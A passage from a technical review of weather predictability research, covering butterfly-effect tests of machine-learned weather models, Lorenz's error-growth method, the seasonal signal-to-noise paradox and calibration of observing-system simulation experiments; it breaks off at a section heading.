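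Its statistical significance is less certain. Martin and colleagues report that the student's global improvement on probabilistic climatology is significant at both lead times, based on a bootstrap over the start dates. They allowed for correlation between successive dates in their maps but don't describe doing so for the global averages. If the score differences on successive dates are as strongly correlated as the overlap between their target periods suggests, 400 start dates are equivalent to about 160 independent ones at four weeks and 67 at twelve. The confidence ranges should then be about 1.6 and 2.4 times as wide, which could affect whether gains of 1% or 2% are significant.

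The gains over the tropical ocean are large enough that neither problem is likely to explain them. It is harder to tell how much forecasting ability those gains required. Martin and colleagues used damped persistence as a baseline only for real weather. Using it in the simulated atmosphere too would have shown how much of the student's advantage comes simply from warm water's tendency to stay warm.

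## Checking how fast errors grow in the simulated atmosphere

If errors grow too slowly in the nature run's model, forecasts look too good, and the effect can be large. Suppose a forecast is useful until its starting error has grown twentyfold, which takes 4.3 doublings. The forecast would stay useful for six and a half days at a doubling time of 1.5 days, the rate implied earlier for ECMWF's real forecasts, but for ten days at 2.3 days, the rate implied for Martin and colleagues' simulated atmosphere. Researchers cannot detect this problem by scoring forecasts against the nature run, so they have to measure error growth separately.

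### How a tiny error spreads

Physics-based simulations suggest that very small errors grow in three stages. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, summarise this account, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2007:

1. The error grows extremely fast in showers and thunderstorms, where condensing water vapour releases heat. Within 6 to 12 hours, two runs that began almost identical have unrelated clouds.
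2. The differences spread out from the clouds through gravity waves and through air flowing outwards at the cloud tops. Winds and pressures then adjust towards their usual balance, which leaves small differences in the larger-scale flow.
3. These balanced differences grow and spread to larger weather systems. After about two weeks, even the largest patterns are unrelated.

Errors in real forecasts start in the third stage because the analyses already contain large-scale errors. Selz and Craig cite an earlier estimate that initial errors would have to shrink to about 10% of their current size before the first two stages mattered more than the direct growth of large-scale errors.

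Whether predictability has a limit depends on how the growth rate changes as errors shrink. If errors always grew exponentially, as in the chaotic stage that *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) describes, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by one doubling time, and an accurate enough analysis could extend it indefinitely.

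If smaller errors grow faster, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less than the one before. Suppose the first halving gains one day and each later one gains 80% as much as the last. Ten halvings, which cut the error to about 0.1%, then gain 4.5 days instead of ten, and further halvings can never bring the total above five. Selz and Craig use "butterfly effect" for this finite limit, not just for the sensitivity to starting conditions that every chaotic system has.

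### How to run the test

The basic test is an identical-twin experiment with much smaller starting errors than usual:

1. Pick several start dates from the nature run.
2. Run the model twice from exactly the same state. Any difference between the runs is numerical noise. A repeat at higher numerical precision, or on another type of processor, can reveal rounding errors that two identical runs would share.
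3. Add tiny perturbations to each starting state and run the model from the results.
4. Plot the difference between the runs against lead time on a logarithmic scale. A constant doubling time gives a straight line, and faster growth of small errors makes the line steeper at the start.
5. Calculate an energy spectrum of the differences, to see at what scales they begin and how they spread.
6. Repeat the test with smaller and smaller perturbations, and note how much longer each set of forecasts stays useful.

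A common measure of the difference is the difference kinetic energy, or DKE. For an ensemble with east-west wind u and north-south wind v, it is

DKE = variance of u + variance of v,

where the variances are taken across the members. Once the members are unrelated, DKE levels off at about twice the ordinary kinetic energy, whose formula contains a factor of one-half that DKE lacks. DKE is a squared quantity, so it doubles in half the time that an RMSE does. Published doubling times are comparable only if they refer to the same measure.

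### Machine-learned models and a physics-based reference

The pilot study *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that tiny errors did not grow rapidly in the Pangu model. If that were accurate, weather would have no predictability limit. With perturbations as large as present analysis errors, however, Pangu broadly agreed with physics-based simulations.

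The 2026 study extended the test to Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and the hybrid NeuralGCM. The reference was ICON, a physics-based model from the German weather service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, run at grid spacings of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 km. The 2.5 km version simulates thunderstorms directly, while the other three approximate their effects. Selz and Craig included the 80 km version because its output is about as smooth as that of most of the machine-learned models.

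All the runs started on 26 June 2021, when there were many thunderstorms over North America. For each five-member ensemble, Selz and Craig took five perturbations from ECMWF's ensemble of data assimilations, cut them to 0.1% of their size and added them to ECMWF's analysis. For the 2.5 km runs, they instead added them to a one-day ICON forecast, which already contained small-scale weather. GenCast normally uses random numbers to produce its spread, so they gave every GenCast member the same random numbers. They followed the winds at 300 hPa, near the level of the jet stream, for three days.

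They checked for six characteristics that the three-stage account predicts. The machine-learned runs fell into two groups, depending on whether they produced numerical noise:

| Characteristic | ICON | Runs without noise | Runs with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny errors grow very fast at first | Yes | No | To varying degrees |
| Early growth occurs where it rains | Yes | No | No |
| The error pattern differs from an ordinary ensemble's | Yes (correlation about 0.2) | No (above 0.5) | Varies with the noise |
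| Errors first peak at the smallest scales | Yes | No | Partly, because of the noise |
| Most growth comes from air spreading out or converging | Yes (over 50%) | No (30–40%) | No |
| Predictability has a limit | Yes (12–13 days) | No | To varying degrees |

In the 2.5 km ICON runs, DKE increased about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The wind differences therefore grew about 300-fold, so perturbations cut to a thousandth of their normal size grew back to almost a third of that size in half a day. Growth was somewhat slower on the coarser grids, but even the 80 km version showed all six characteristics. A coarse grid alone therefore doesn't explain why the machine-learned models lacked them. The 80 km result also suggests that a physics-based nature run doesn't need a kilometre-scale grid to have roughly the right kind of error growth.

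To test for a predictability limit, Selz and Craig ran more 45-day ensembles with ten perturbation sizes, from 100% to 0.1%. They counted a forecast as useful until its DKE reached a quarter of the final level in ICON. They left out the 2.5 km version of ICON because it needed too much computing time. In the other ICON versions, the useful period lengthened steadily as the perturbations shrank to about 10%, and then by less and less. In the machine-learned runs without noise, it kept lengthening at the same rate down to 0.1%.

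### Noise that depends on the processor

The group without noise consisted of Pangu, Aurora, and the CPU (ordinary processor) runs of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, tiny errors grew faster at first on graphics processors (GPUs) than on CPUs. GraphCast running on a GPU came closest to ICON's initial growth, but its DKE was about five times smaller on a CPU. Pangu behaved the same on both. Selz and Craig could run Aurora and GenCast only on GPUs.

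The processor cannot change how real thunderstorms amplify errors, so this is strong evidence that the fast growth was artificial. Selz and Craig think the cause is probably the lower numerical precision that the models use on GPUs, which can produce rounding errors larger than the 0.1% perturbations. Some GPU calculations also give slightly different results each time they are run. The differences between forecasts were spread fairly evenly across the map instead of being concentrated in rainy areas, and at small scales they stopped growing at less than a tenth of the difference between unrelated weather states.

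A growth curve can therefore look realistic even when the errors grow in an unrealistic way. GraphCast's error growth on a GPU suggested a plausible predictability limit of about 15 days. But the noise mostly affected the large-scale flow directly, because a small part of the noise was already at large scales and grew there.

Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, disputes the claim that AI weather models lack a butterfly effect. In Leung's experiments, Pangu's track forecasts for Typhoon Khanun, which zigzagged in 2023, could be sensitive to the starting perturbations. This does not contradict Selz and Craig's result, because ordinary exponential growth is enough to send a typhoon in a different direction. Experiments would show a finite limit to predictability only if smaller perturbations grew faster than larger ones.

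### Why the models lack fast early growth

Architecture made little difference. Neither Aurora nor NeuralGCM reproduced the effect, although Aurora is much larger than Pangu and trained on far more varied data, and NeuralGCM calculates large-scale air motion from physical equations. GenCast also failed to reproduce it despite retaining realistic energy down to about 300 km, so a good energy spectrum does not guarantee realistic error growth.

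Selz and Craig attribute this result to the training data. All the models were trained on analyses or reanalyses, whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the perturbations in the test. Two training states that differ by only 0.1% of the analysis error may represent the same real weather. A deterministic model trained to minimise its average error should therefore give nearly the same forecast for both.

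One remedy would be to train a model on a long, high-resolution nature run, whose states are known exactly. Selz and Craig think this could work in theory but would probably need an impractically long simulation and a very large network. They also object that the model would learn to imitate the physics-based model instead of the real atmosphere, but this would not matter in a perfect-model experiment.

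### What this means for realistic starting errors

After about 48 hours, errors grew at similar rates in all the models, both physics-based and machine-learned. So the machine-learned models may reproduce the third stage reasonably well, which is the stage that matters for forecasts with today's starting errors. A perfect-model experiment with starting errors of that size can give useful results even if its nature run comes from an emulator.

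Using an emulator to study far more accurate analyses would be much riskier. ICON also gained forecast time steadily as analysis errors were reduced to about 10% of their present size, so an emulator may give a fair idea of the benefit down to that level. Below it, an emulator without fast early growth would show the same gain from every further improvement, although the real gains would probably shrink. An experiment on the value of near-perfect observations should therefore take its nature run from a physics-based model.

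The agreement after 48 hours is also limited evidence, because it comes from global averages on one date, with five members and a single physics-based model for comparison. Selz and Craig warn that small-scale errors may matter more when, for example, thunderstorms cover much of North America or a tropical cyclone turns into a mid-latitude storm. They also did not test DLESyM, whose slow error growth led Martin and colleagues to enlarge their starting error. Each emulator therefore needs its own test, with perturbations of the size and structure that the experiment will use.

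### Models that generate their own spread

Many newer machine-learned models add random noise inside the network to produce different forecasts from the same starting state. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, studied four of them: GenCast, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and the probabilistic version of NeuralGCM. They ran 50 members of each for five days from the date that Selz and Craig used, and compared the winds at 500 hPa with those in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

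At scales of about 4,000 km and above, spread grew realistically in all four models. AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM started with too little spread but caught up with ECMWF's ensemble after about 12 hours. At about 400 km, NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of the DKE in ECMWF's ensemble. Its small-scale spread shrank for a few hours and then levelled off, instead of growing quickly.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the machine-learned models have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of small-scale errors, but their experiment supports this mainly for NeuralGCM. At 400 km, the spread in ECMWF's ensemble had already reached its maximum, and the other three models started with about as much, so their spread had little room to grow. A test for the butterfly effect requires tiny differences in the starting state and identical random numbers for every member. Selz and Craig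 ran such a test with the probabilistic NeuralGCM and found no significant difference from the deterministic version.

The kinetic energy of individual forecasts revealed another problem. Over four and a half days, ECMWF's model lost energy at small scales. NeuralGCM did too, though it had too little small-scale energy throughout. GenCast and AIFS-ENS gained energy there, possibly because their noise is unrelated from one point to the next. Chen and colleagues interpreted the loss in ECMWF's model as energy moving to larger scales. But friction and other damping also remove small-scale energy, and the change in total small-scale energy isn't enough to distinguish these effects from a transfer to larger scales.

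A larger study of GenCast, covering forecasts throughout 2021, reached a similar conclusion. *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) found that GenCast's errors grew too weakly at the largest scales and that its small-scale winds resembled white noise from the first forecast step. According to *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an article about the study, the problem with the small-scale winds appeared below about 400 km, where the rotating part of the wind and the part that spreads out or converges had equal energy, as in random noise. Four versions of GenCast and AIFS-ENS all had this fault.

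*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* had reported that GenCast's power spectra closely matched ERA5's after both one and 15 days. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because random noise can supply roughly the right amount of energy without the right structure. Researchers checking a nature run should therefore examine the structure of its small-scale winds and how their energy changes, as well as how much energy they have.

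If the model used as the truth generates random noise internally, even a forecast from the exact true state will diverge from the nature run unless it uses the same random numbers. This divergence sets a minimum forecast error that improving the starting state cannot remove. The researcher should measure this minimum separately, before adding any starting error, by running several forecasts from one exact state with different random numbers.

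### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Selz and Craig regard the missing early growth as a fault. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, suggest that it may instead reflect the real atmosphere, where small-scale errors may only weakly influence the large-scale flow.

They used a version of GraphCast with a 1° grid and looked for the starting states that would have given the best forecasts of real weather in 2020. For each start time, they ran a two-day forecast from the ERA5 state and compared it with ERA5 for the same two days. Software then traced the error back through the network to find how each number in the starting state had contributed to it. They adjusted the state to reduce the error, repeated this up to 100 times, then extended the forecast by three days and continued adjusting.

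For 732 start times, they optimised the forecasts over 14 days. The weighted mean-square error at day ten fell by at least 77% in every case and by 86% on average, which corresponds to a reduction of about 63% in root-mean-square error. They also optimised 61 forecasts over 32 days, using higher numerical precision. The anomaly correlation for the height of the 500 hPa surface stayed above 0.6, a common threshold for useful skill, until day 27.5 and remained statistically significant until day 33.

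Vonich and Hakim define the limit of predictability as the lead time beyond which changing the starting state no longer reduces the error. They argue that if small-scale errors inevitably ruined forecasts after two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast for a month. They do not claim that forecasters could find such states in advance.

However, finding a good starting state does not show that the weather is predictable from a realistic one. In an identical-twin experiment, the exact true state gives a perfect forecast at every lead time, however chaotic the model is. The usual limit on predictability depends on how quickly nearby states diverge. Vonich and Hakim's case is stronger than this comparison suggests, because they forecast the real atmosphere with a model that contains no thunderstorms. But they chose the starting states using the later weather, which already included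 any effects of thunderstorms. The optimisation could have reproduced those effects through small changes to the initial large-scale flow.

GraphCast is sensitive enough to its initial conditions that a tiny adjustment could plausibly change the whole weather pattern a few weeks later. Vonich and Hakim ran a twin test with white noise about a quarter as large as typical analysis errors. The differences between the forecasts shrank at first, then doubled about once a day from day three. The 14-day optimisation also reached the limits of ordinary numerical precision, because longer forecasts required ever finer adjustments.

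Almost all the long-range skill also lies within the period used to choose the starting state. The 32-day optimisation gave significant skill until day 33. When the optimisation covered only 14 days, errors began to grow at their usual rate after day 14 and matched those of the ordinary forecasts by about day 30. Vonich and Hakim note that the two input states contain only 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they had to fit. But the states still contain about ten million adjustable numbers, and weather is so similar at neighbouring places and times that fitting it is much easier than the percentage implies.

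The adjustments may also exploit quirks of GraphCast, much as tiny changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it. Vonich and Hakim consider this unlikely, partly because they were reducing error rather than increasing it and partly because running the optimisation ten times as long hardly lowered the error further. Neither point rules it out, since a network's quirks can also be used to reduce error.

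Their best physical evidence is that the average adjustment strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other research suggests that ERA5 underestimates this circulation. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced errors by only 1–2%, so nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

Vonich and Hakim gave the optimised states to Pangu to test whether they were better starting states or corrections for GraphCast's own faults. States closer to the real atmosphere should have improved Pangu's forecasts too. Pangu's mean-square error for the height of the 500 hPa surface fell by 21% at day four, when the gain was largest, compared with a 62% reduction in error for GraphCast. Some of Pangu's forecasts got worse. The two models had improved by similar amounts in an earlier study of a single heatwave,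 so the larger sample weakened the evidence that the gains came from better starting states.

Pangu was at some disadvantage because it uses only one of the two optimised states and needs data interpolated to a finer grid. Vonich and Hakim still accept that the adjustments combine real improvements to the analysis with corrections for GraphCast's errors. The gain in Pangu is good evidence for some real improvement over several days, but not for a month of predictability. A test with the MERRA-2 reanalysis gave similar results for 12 dates, so the effect does not depend on ERA5, but this test also used GraphCast.

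A perfect-model experiment could help settle the question. Researchers could optimise GraphCast's starting states against a nature run from a physics-based model such as ICON, in which small errors are known to limit predictability to about two weeks. If GraphCast could again match a month of weather, that would show that the method cannot detect a two-week limit even where one exists. If the optimisation failed after about two weeks, Vonich and Hakim's result for the real atmosphere would be much harder to dismiss.

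## What success in the simulated atmosphere says about real forecasts

### Two error curves from one archive

In 1982, Lorenz found a way to measure both potential skill (how well a model predicts its own atmosphere) and actual skill from forecasts that ECMWF had already made. ECMWF ran a ten-day forecast every day, so for each date its archive held an analysis and ten forecasts started one to ten days earlier. Lorenz calculated two sets of root-mean-square differences over the globe in the height of the 500 hPa surface, using 100 days from 1 December 1980.

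The first set compared each forecast with the analysis for the same date. Plotted against lead time, these differences give the actual error curve.

The second set compared forecasts started on successive days. For example, the one-day forecast for 20 January and the analysis for 20 January are slightly different versions of the same state. ECMWF's model had continued from both, producing two-day and one-day forecasts for 21 January, then three-day and two-day forecasts for 22 January. The growing difference between the paired forecasts shows how fast two runs of the same model move apart. In effect, this is an identical-twin experiment in which the newer forecast stands in for the truth and the older one starts with an error about as large as that of a one-day forecast.

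If the forecasts had used a perfect model after the first day, and if errors grow in the real atmosphere as they do in the model, forecast errors would have followed this second, lower curve. The gap between the curves therefore estimates how much a better model alone could improve forecasts.

The smallest differences, about 25 m, took roughly three and a half days to double. Larger ones grew more slowly and levelled off at about 110 m, the typical difference between unrelated forecast maps. To find the growth rate of very small errors, Lorenz assumed that

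dE/dt = aE − bE²,

where E is the error and t the lead time. The first term makes small errors grow exponentially, and the second slows the growth as they become large. The error stops growing at L = a/b, and very small errors double in T = ln 2/a. The solution is

E/(L − E) = [E₀/(L − E₀)] × 2^(t/T),

where E₀ is the starting error. The best fit gave L = 109.9 m and T = 2.40 days. With these values, an error of 25 m should take 3.6 days to reach 50 m, close to what the curve shows.

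Lorenz gave an optimistic and a pessimistic reading of the gap. On the optimistic reading, better models would bring the upper curve down to the lower one, and skilful forecasts would eventually extend beyond two weeks. On the pessimistic reading, errors would grow faster in more realistic models, so the lower curve would rise as the upper one fell, and they would meet closer to the upper curve's original position.

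Lorenz found some support for the pessimistic view in the same data. When he adjusted the forecasts to have the same average and variability as the analyses, the actual errors grew more slowly, but the estimated doubling time also fell, to 2.16 days. For the Northern Hemisphere alone it was 1.85 days, which he attributed to active winter weather. In that hemisphere, actual errors would have had to grow only about 25% more slowly to match the perfect-model rate. He estimated that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time without any improvement in the one-day forecasts, and that halving the one-day error would add another two days.

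These figures come from one variable in one winter. Lorenz also calculated the adjustments from the same 100 days he used to score the adjusted forecasts, so those forecasts probably look somewhat better than they would have on new dates.

### How the gap changed

*Atmospheric predictability revisited* (2013) repeated the calculation for the winters of 1985/86 and 2010/11. Between those winters, ECMWF refined its model's grid from 125 km to 16 km and greatly improved its data assimilation. Ten-day forecasts in the later winter were about as good as eight-day forecasts in the earlier one, and the actual and perfect-model curves were much closer together.

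The lower curve had also changed as the pessimistic reading predicts. From about day three, errors grew faster in the newer model than in the older one, and by about day six its perfect-model error was larger, although it had started from a smaller difference. The perfect-model test of 1985/86 had therefore overestimated how much a better model would improve forecasts. The study attributes this to too little variability in the older model. Summer forecasts from 1986 and 2011 gave a similar result.

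A narrow gap does not prove that a model is nearly perfect. According to the study, chaotic error growth may hide model error at longer lead times. A better model also improves the analysis, and Lorenz's method attributes that gain to a better starting state.

Applying the method to ensemble means is more problematic. In the winter of 2010/11, the difference between successive ensemble means levelled off after about a week and began to shrink after about ten days, while the actual error kept growing. The study takes this wide gap as a sign of great potential for improvement, but two ensemble means can agree simply because both have become smooth and are approaching climatology. The real atmosphere follows a single course and never becomes smooth in this way, so even a perfect ensemble could not close the gap. A proper perfect-model test would compare an ensemble mean with a single run not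 included in that mean.

Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, applies Lorenz's method to recent ECMWF forecasts and uses the same growth equation to discuss machine-learned models. The paper concludes that forecasts have improved substantially since 1982 but still have considerable errors near the surface. Most estimates of the gap use the height of the 500 hPa surface, which is much smoother than rainfall or temperature near the ground, so a small gap there is a poor guide to the weather that people notice. The method needs extra care with machine-learned models because, if errors grow too slowly in such a model, successive forecasts will agree too well and the lower curve will overstate how much forecasts could improve.

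### Better models or better starting states

Later researchers estimated separately how much forecasts could gain from a perfect model and from nearly perfect starting states. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, ran the ICON model from 12 real starting states on a 40 km grid. They reduced perturbations from ECMWF's ensemble of data assimilations in steps from 100% to 0.1% of their original size. Because the grid was too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms, they added random variations to the model's treatment of convection. Without these variations, forecasts from very accurate starting states stayed useful for 5–10% longer.

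Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, compare the results with ECMWF's real forecasts. They count a forecast as useful until the energy of the wind differences reaches half its final level:

| Starting state | Model | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect | Perfect | 13 days |
| Present accuracy | Perfect | 8.5 days |
| Present accuracy | ECMWF's actual model | 7 days |

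By this estimate, a perfect model would add about a day and a half, and nearly perfect starting states would add another four or five days. Cutting the starting error by 90% would achieve almost all of the gain from better starting states.

The first two rows are perfect-model results, and Selz and colleagues state that they hold only if the perfect-model assumption is good enough. The 8.5-day figure also depends on the size of the perturbations. If real analysis errors were 25% larger than ECMWF's ensemble suggests and errors doubled every 1.5 days, a perfect model would reach the threshold about half a day earlier, which would remove a third of the apparent gain from perfecting the model.

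Starting states can improve without more observations. Craig and Selz cite a comparison of ECMWF's operational forecasts with forecasts from a single system that was kept fixed. Between 2002 and 2018, the operational forecasts gained 1.1 days of skill and the fixed system's forecasts gained 0.3. Only the observations improved for the fixed system, so better observations explain roughly a quarter of the operational gain. The rest came from better models and better use of the observations.

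The total of 13 days is close to the traditional limit of two weeks, but partly by coincidence. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the traditional figure to a 1960s estimate that errors double in five days, far longer than recent estimates, and argues that predictability beyond two weeks is not impossible. The present range also depends on what counts as useful. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, which used global models with grids of 9 km and 3 km, puts it at around ten days instead of seven. The differences between rows of the table are therefore more meaningful than the individual figures.

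### Why potential skill is not a ceiling

A perfect-model experiment measures how predictable the simulated atmosphere is, and the model's faults can make it more or less predictable than the real one. Researchers often treat the score as an upper limit on real skill because a flawed model cannot do better than a flawless one, but that would be correct if both models were forecasting the same atmosphere. The simulated atmosphere was too predictable in the older ECMWF model, and it may be less predictable than the real one in seasonal forecasts.

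The average weather of a season has a predictable part, the signal, which comes from slow influences such as sea temperatures. The rest is noise, the accumulated effect of individual weather systems that nobody can predict so far ahead. If the signal's variance is S and the noise's variance is N, the mean of a very large, perfect ensemble has a correlation with the outcome of

r = √(S/(S + N)).

According to *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts* (Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues, 2024), Kumar showed in 2009 that the expected correlation increases with the signal-to-noise ratio, but not in proportion to it.

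Now suppose that the signal accounts for 40% of the variance in the real atmosphere. A model has the right total variance and predicts the signal's ups and downs at the right times, but at half their real size. The signal's variance in the model is then a quarter of the real value, or 10% of the total:

| What the ensemble mean predicts | Correlation for a very large ensemble |
|---|---|
| Another run of the same model | √0.1 = 0.32 |
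| The real atmosphere | √0.4 = 0.63 |

The model's forecasts correlate twice as strongly with reality as with its own simulations. Correlation depends on the timing of the ups and downs, not their size, so the weak signal doesn't lower the correlation in the second row. Anyone who treated the potential skill of 0.32 as an upper limit would badly underestimate how well the model can forecast the real atmosphere.

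The weak signal does worsen other scores. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, the RMSE of the ensemble mean is 8.4, and doubling every predicted departure from normal would reduce it to 7.7. Detecting the model's signal also takes many members, because averaging only ten leaves too much noise. The correlation with the real atmosphere is 0.46 with ten members and 0.61 with a hundred.

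Becker and colleagues' comparison of seasonal models showed that high potential skill does not guarantee high actual skill either. A perfect-model score can therefore overestimate or underestimate the skill of real forecasts, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

### The signal-to-noise paradox

Climate forecasters call it the signal-to-noise paradox when an ensemble mean predicts the real atmosphere better than it predicts the ensemble's own members. They measure it with the ratio of predictable components:

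ratio = correlation of the ensemble mean with observations / correlation of the ensemble mean with individual members.

In a reliable ensemble, the real atmosphere behaves like one more member, so the ratio should be one, but it was two in the example above. An identical-twin experiment cannot detect this discrepancy because the same model produces both the truth and the members, so they have the same signal-to-noise ratio.

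Weisheimer and colleagues credit Scaife and colleagues and Eade and colleagues with publishing the first evidence in 2014, from forecasts of winter circulation over the North Atlantic. Much of the later work concerns the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a shifting pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland that strongly affects European winters. Smith (2020), drawing on a 2018 review by Scaife and Smith, notes that researchers sometimes use model ensembles to estimate the upper limit of predictability, but that this does not work here. In a later presentation, Smith gives the example of NAO forecasts averaged over years two to nine. The ensemble mean has a correlation of 0.79 with observations, so it should explain 62% of the observed variation, but it varies far too little for that.

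#### Proposed explanations

Most physical explanations start from the idea that the predictable signal in models is too weak. Models seem to underestimate how strongly the tropics influence weather at higher latitudes. This happens even when researchers give a model the observed sea temperatures, so errors in predicting the ocean cannot be the whole cause. The influence of the quasi-biennial oscillation, a regular reversal of winds high above the equator, also appears too weak. When researchers mathematically adjusted existing forecasts to strengthen its link with the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), the discrepancy disappeared. This is good evidence that a missing signal could account for the paradox, but it does not explain why the models lack that signal.

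Another candidate is eddy feedback, in which passing storms reinforce the large-scale wind pattern that steers them. If a model's storms reinforce it too weakly, its atmosphere will respond too little to a distant influence. Weisheimer and colleagues report that the feedback is too weak over the North Atlantic in almost all current climate models. According to *Missing eddy feedback may explain weak signal to noise ratios*, members of most seasonal ensembles vary by a realistic amount, but their predictable signal is too weak over large parts of both hemispheres.

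Other suggested faults include poor exchange of heat between ocean and atmosphere, and simulated weather patterns that do not last long enough. Coarse grids could contribute to several of these faults. In one set of forecasts for years ahead, a finer grid improved both skill and the signal-to-noise ratio, but it is unclear which of its effects was responsible. Weisheimer and colleagues expect that several faults act together.

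#### How much of it is chance

Some of the evidence for the paradox may come from short records. Suppose an ensemble is reliable and its true correlation with the outcome is 0.32. Over 20 winters, the measured correlation would be 0.6 or higher about 7% of the time. Researchers who examine many regions and seasons should therefore expect to find a few apparent paradoxes.

Longer records have weakened the evidence for the signal-to-noise paradox. In seasonal forecasts covering 110 years, the ratio over parts of the North Atlantic was above one towards the end of the twentieth century but not in its early or middle decades. For the winter NAO, the uncertainty was so large that no period had a ratio reliably above one, and a few extreme winters dominated the result. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in large-ensemble subseasonal forecasts* (2024) found an apparent paradox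 in NAO forecasts a few weeks ahead for 2001–2020, but not across 3,120 start dates between 1959 and 2023.

The formula used for the ratio also matters. Roberts (2026), in *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components*, shows that the original formula by Eade and colleagues gives values that are too low for small ensembles. Noise left in the ensemble mean lowers its correlation with observations and makes the model's signal look stronger than it is. A revision by Hardiman and colleagues in 2022 corrected the second effect but not the first. Roberts corrects both by estimating the signal's variance as

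signal variance = variance of the ensemble mean − (average variance of members about their mean)/M,

where M is the number of members. In the earlier example, where the true ratio is two, the expected results are:

| Formula | 10 members | 50 members |
|---|---|---|
| Eade and colleagues | 1.05 | 1.69 |
| Hardiman and colleagues | 1.45 | 1.84 |
| Roberts | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With ten members, the original formula would almost completely hide a serious fault. Small ensembles therefore cannot explain high ratios from that formula, but short records can. Roberts's estimate of the signal variance may be negative when the signal is weak and there are few cases. He recommends reporting negative estimates because they show that the data are insufficient to identify a signal.

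*The Signal-to-Noise Paradox for Interannual Surface Atmospheric Temperature Predictions* argues that the situation is not really paradoxical, since it is expected whenever the relative strength of the signal is lower in the model than in reality, and that it always means the ensemble is unreliable. This seems the most useful view. Whether or not the NAO results hold up, low potential skill several months ahead is weak evidence that the real atmosphere is unpredictable.

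### Repeating a real experiment in simulation

Groups that run OSSEs can test more directly whether their results apply to real forecasts, through a process called calibration. They remove an existing instrument's data from the real assimilation system and measure how much the forecasts worsen. They then remove the simulated version of that data from the OSSE and check whether the forecasts worsen by a similar amount. If not, they adjust the simulated observations, usually by changing their errors, and repeat the comparison.

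The effect of a single instrument is often so small that calibration needs a great many forecasts. When Geer removed one satellite instrument from ECMWF's system, the five-day error of the 500 hPa height rose by 0.18 m, with a 95% range of about 0.08 to 0.28 m even after 1,885 forecasts. An OSSE group that repeated this in a one-year nature run, with two forecasts a day and the same variability, would get a result uncertain by about 0.16 m either way. Even if the simulated instrument had no effect, or twice the real effect, the difference from the real result would not be statistically significant. Removing a whole class of instruments, such as all weather balloons, has a larger effect and so gives a more useful test.

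Critics object that an OSSE is too easy when the forecast model resembles the nature run's model. The usual reply is to increase the simulated observation errors until forecast errors match those of the real system. This can give the right score for the wrong reason. Suppose that, at some lead time, the real forecast error of 100 combines an error of 60 from the starting state with an independent model error of 80. In the OSSE, the model error is only 40, so the group raises the starting state's contribution to 92 to reach the same total:

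| | Error now | Error after halving the starting state's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Real system | √(60² + 80²) = 100 | √(30² + 80²) = 85 |
| OSSE | √(92² + 40²) ≈ 100 | √(46² + 40²) ≈ 61 |

The OSSE matches today's forecasts perfectly, but it predicts a 39% improvement from better observations when the real improvement would be 15%. A group can guard against this by also matching the real system's errors at several lead times, the size of its assimilation corrections, and the effect of removing instruments.

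Another objection is that a simulation that correctly predicts the benefit of existing instruments may not do so for a new one. A satellite that measures wind could correct errors that no existing satellite affects. Calibrating with the most similar existing data, such as winds from balloons and aircraft, reduces this uncertainty but cannot eliminate it. The simulation probably ranks two designs for the same instrument more reliably than it predicts the size of either one's benefit, because many of its faults affect both designs.

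### From DLESyM's atmosphere to real weather

After the perfect-model experiment, Martin and colleagues tested their four-week student model on real weather from 2018 to 2022. The student had been trained on DLESyM's simulated climate, which differs somewhat from the real one, so they first continued its training on ERA5 data from 1980 to 2016. To avoid overfitting this short record, they updated only some parts of the network and reduced the size of each adjustment tenfold. This retraining took 2.4 hours, compared with 20 for the original training.

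The retrained student still had systematic errors, so its forecasts needed the same bias correction as ECMWF's, based on the previous 20 years. The perfect-model experiment did not show that this would be necessary, because there the student trained on the same kind of atmosphere it later forecast. Most of those 20 years were also in the retraining data, so the correction would have been incomplete if the student's errors were smaller in years it had trained on.

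The researchers compared forecasts of average near-surface temperature four weeks ahead with those from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble. They also tested an identical network trained only on ERA5, as well as linear models, which multiply the current pattern of temperature anomalies by a fixed matrix. The scores below show how much each method improved on the fair CRPS of probabilistic climatology. A negative score means the method did worse than climatology.

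| Forecast | Land | Ocean |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | −0.7% | 10.9% |
| Student, trained on simulations and ERA5 | −2.9% | 6.1% |
| Same network, trained on ERA5 only | −6.8% | 2.8% |
| Linear model, simulations only | −0.2% | 0.4% |
| Linear model, ERA5 only | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Linear model, simulations and ERA5 | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Damped persistence | −9.5% | −4.3% |

No method was significantly better than climatology over land as a whole. Over the ocean, ECMWF clearly outperformed the student. The best linear model came between them, and it was significantly better than ECMWF in parts of North America and Eurasia.

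#### What carried over

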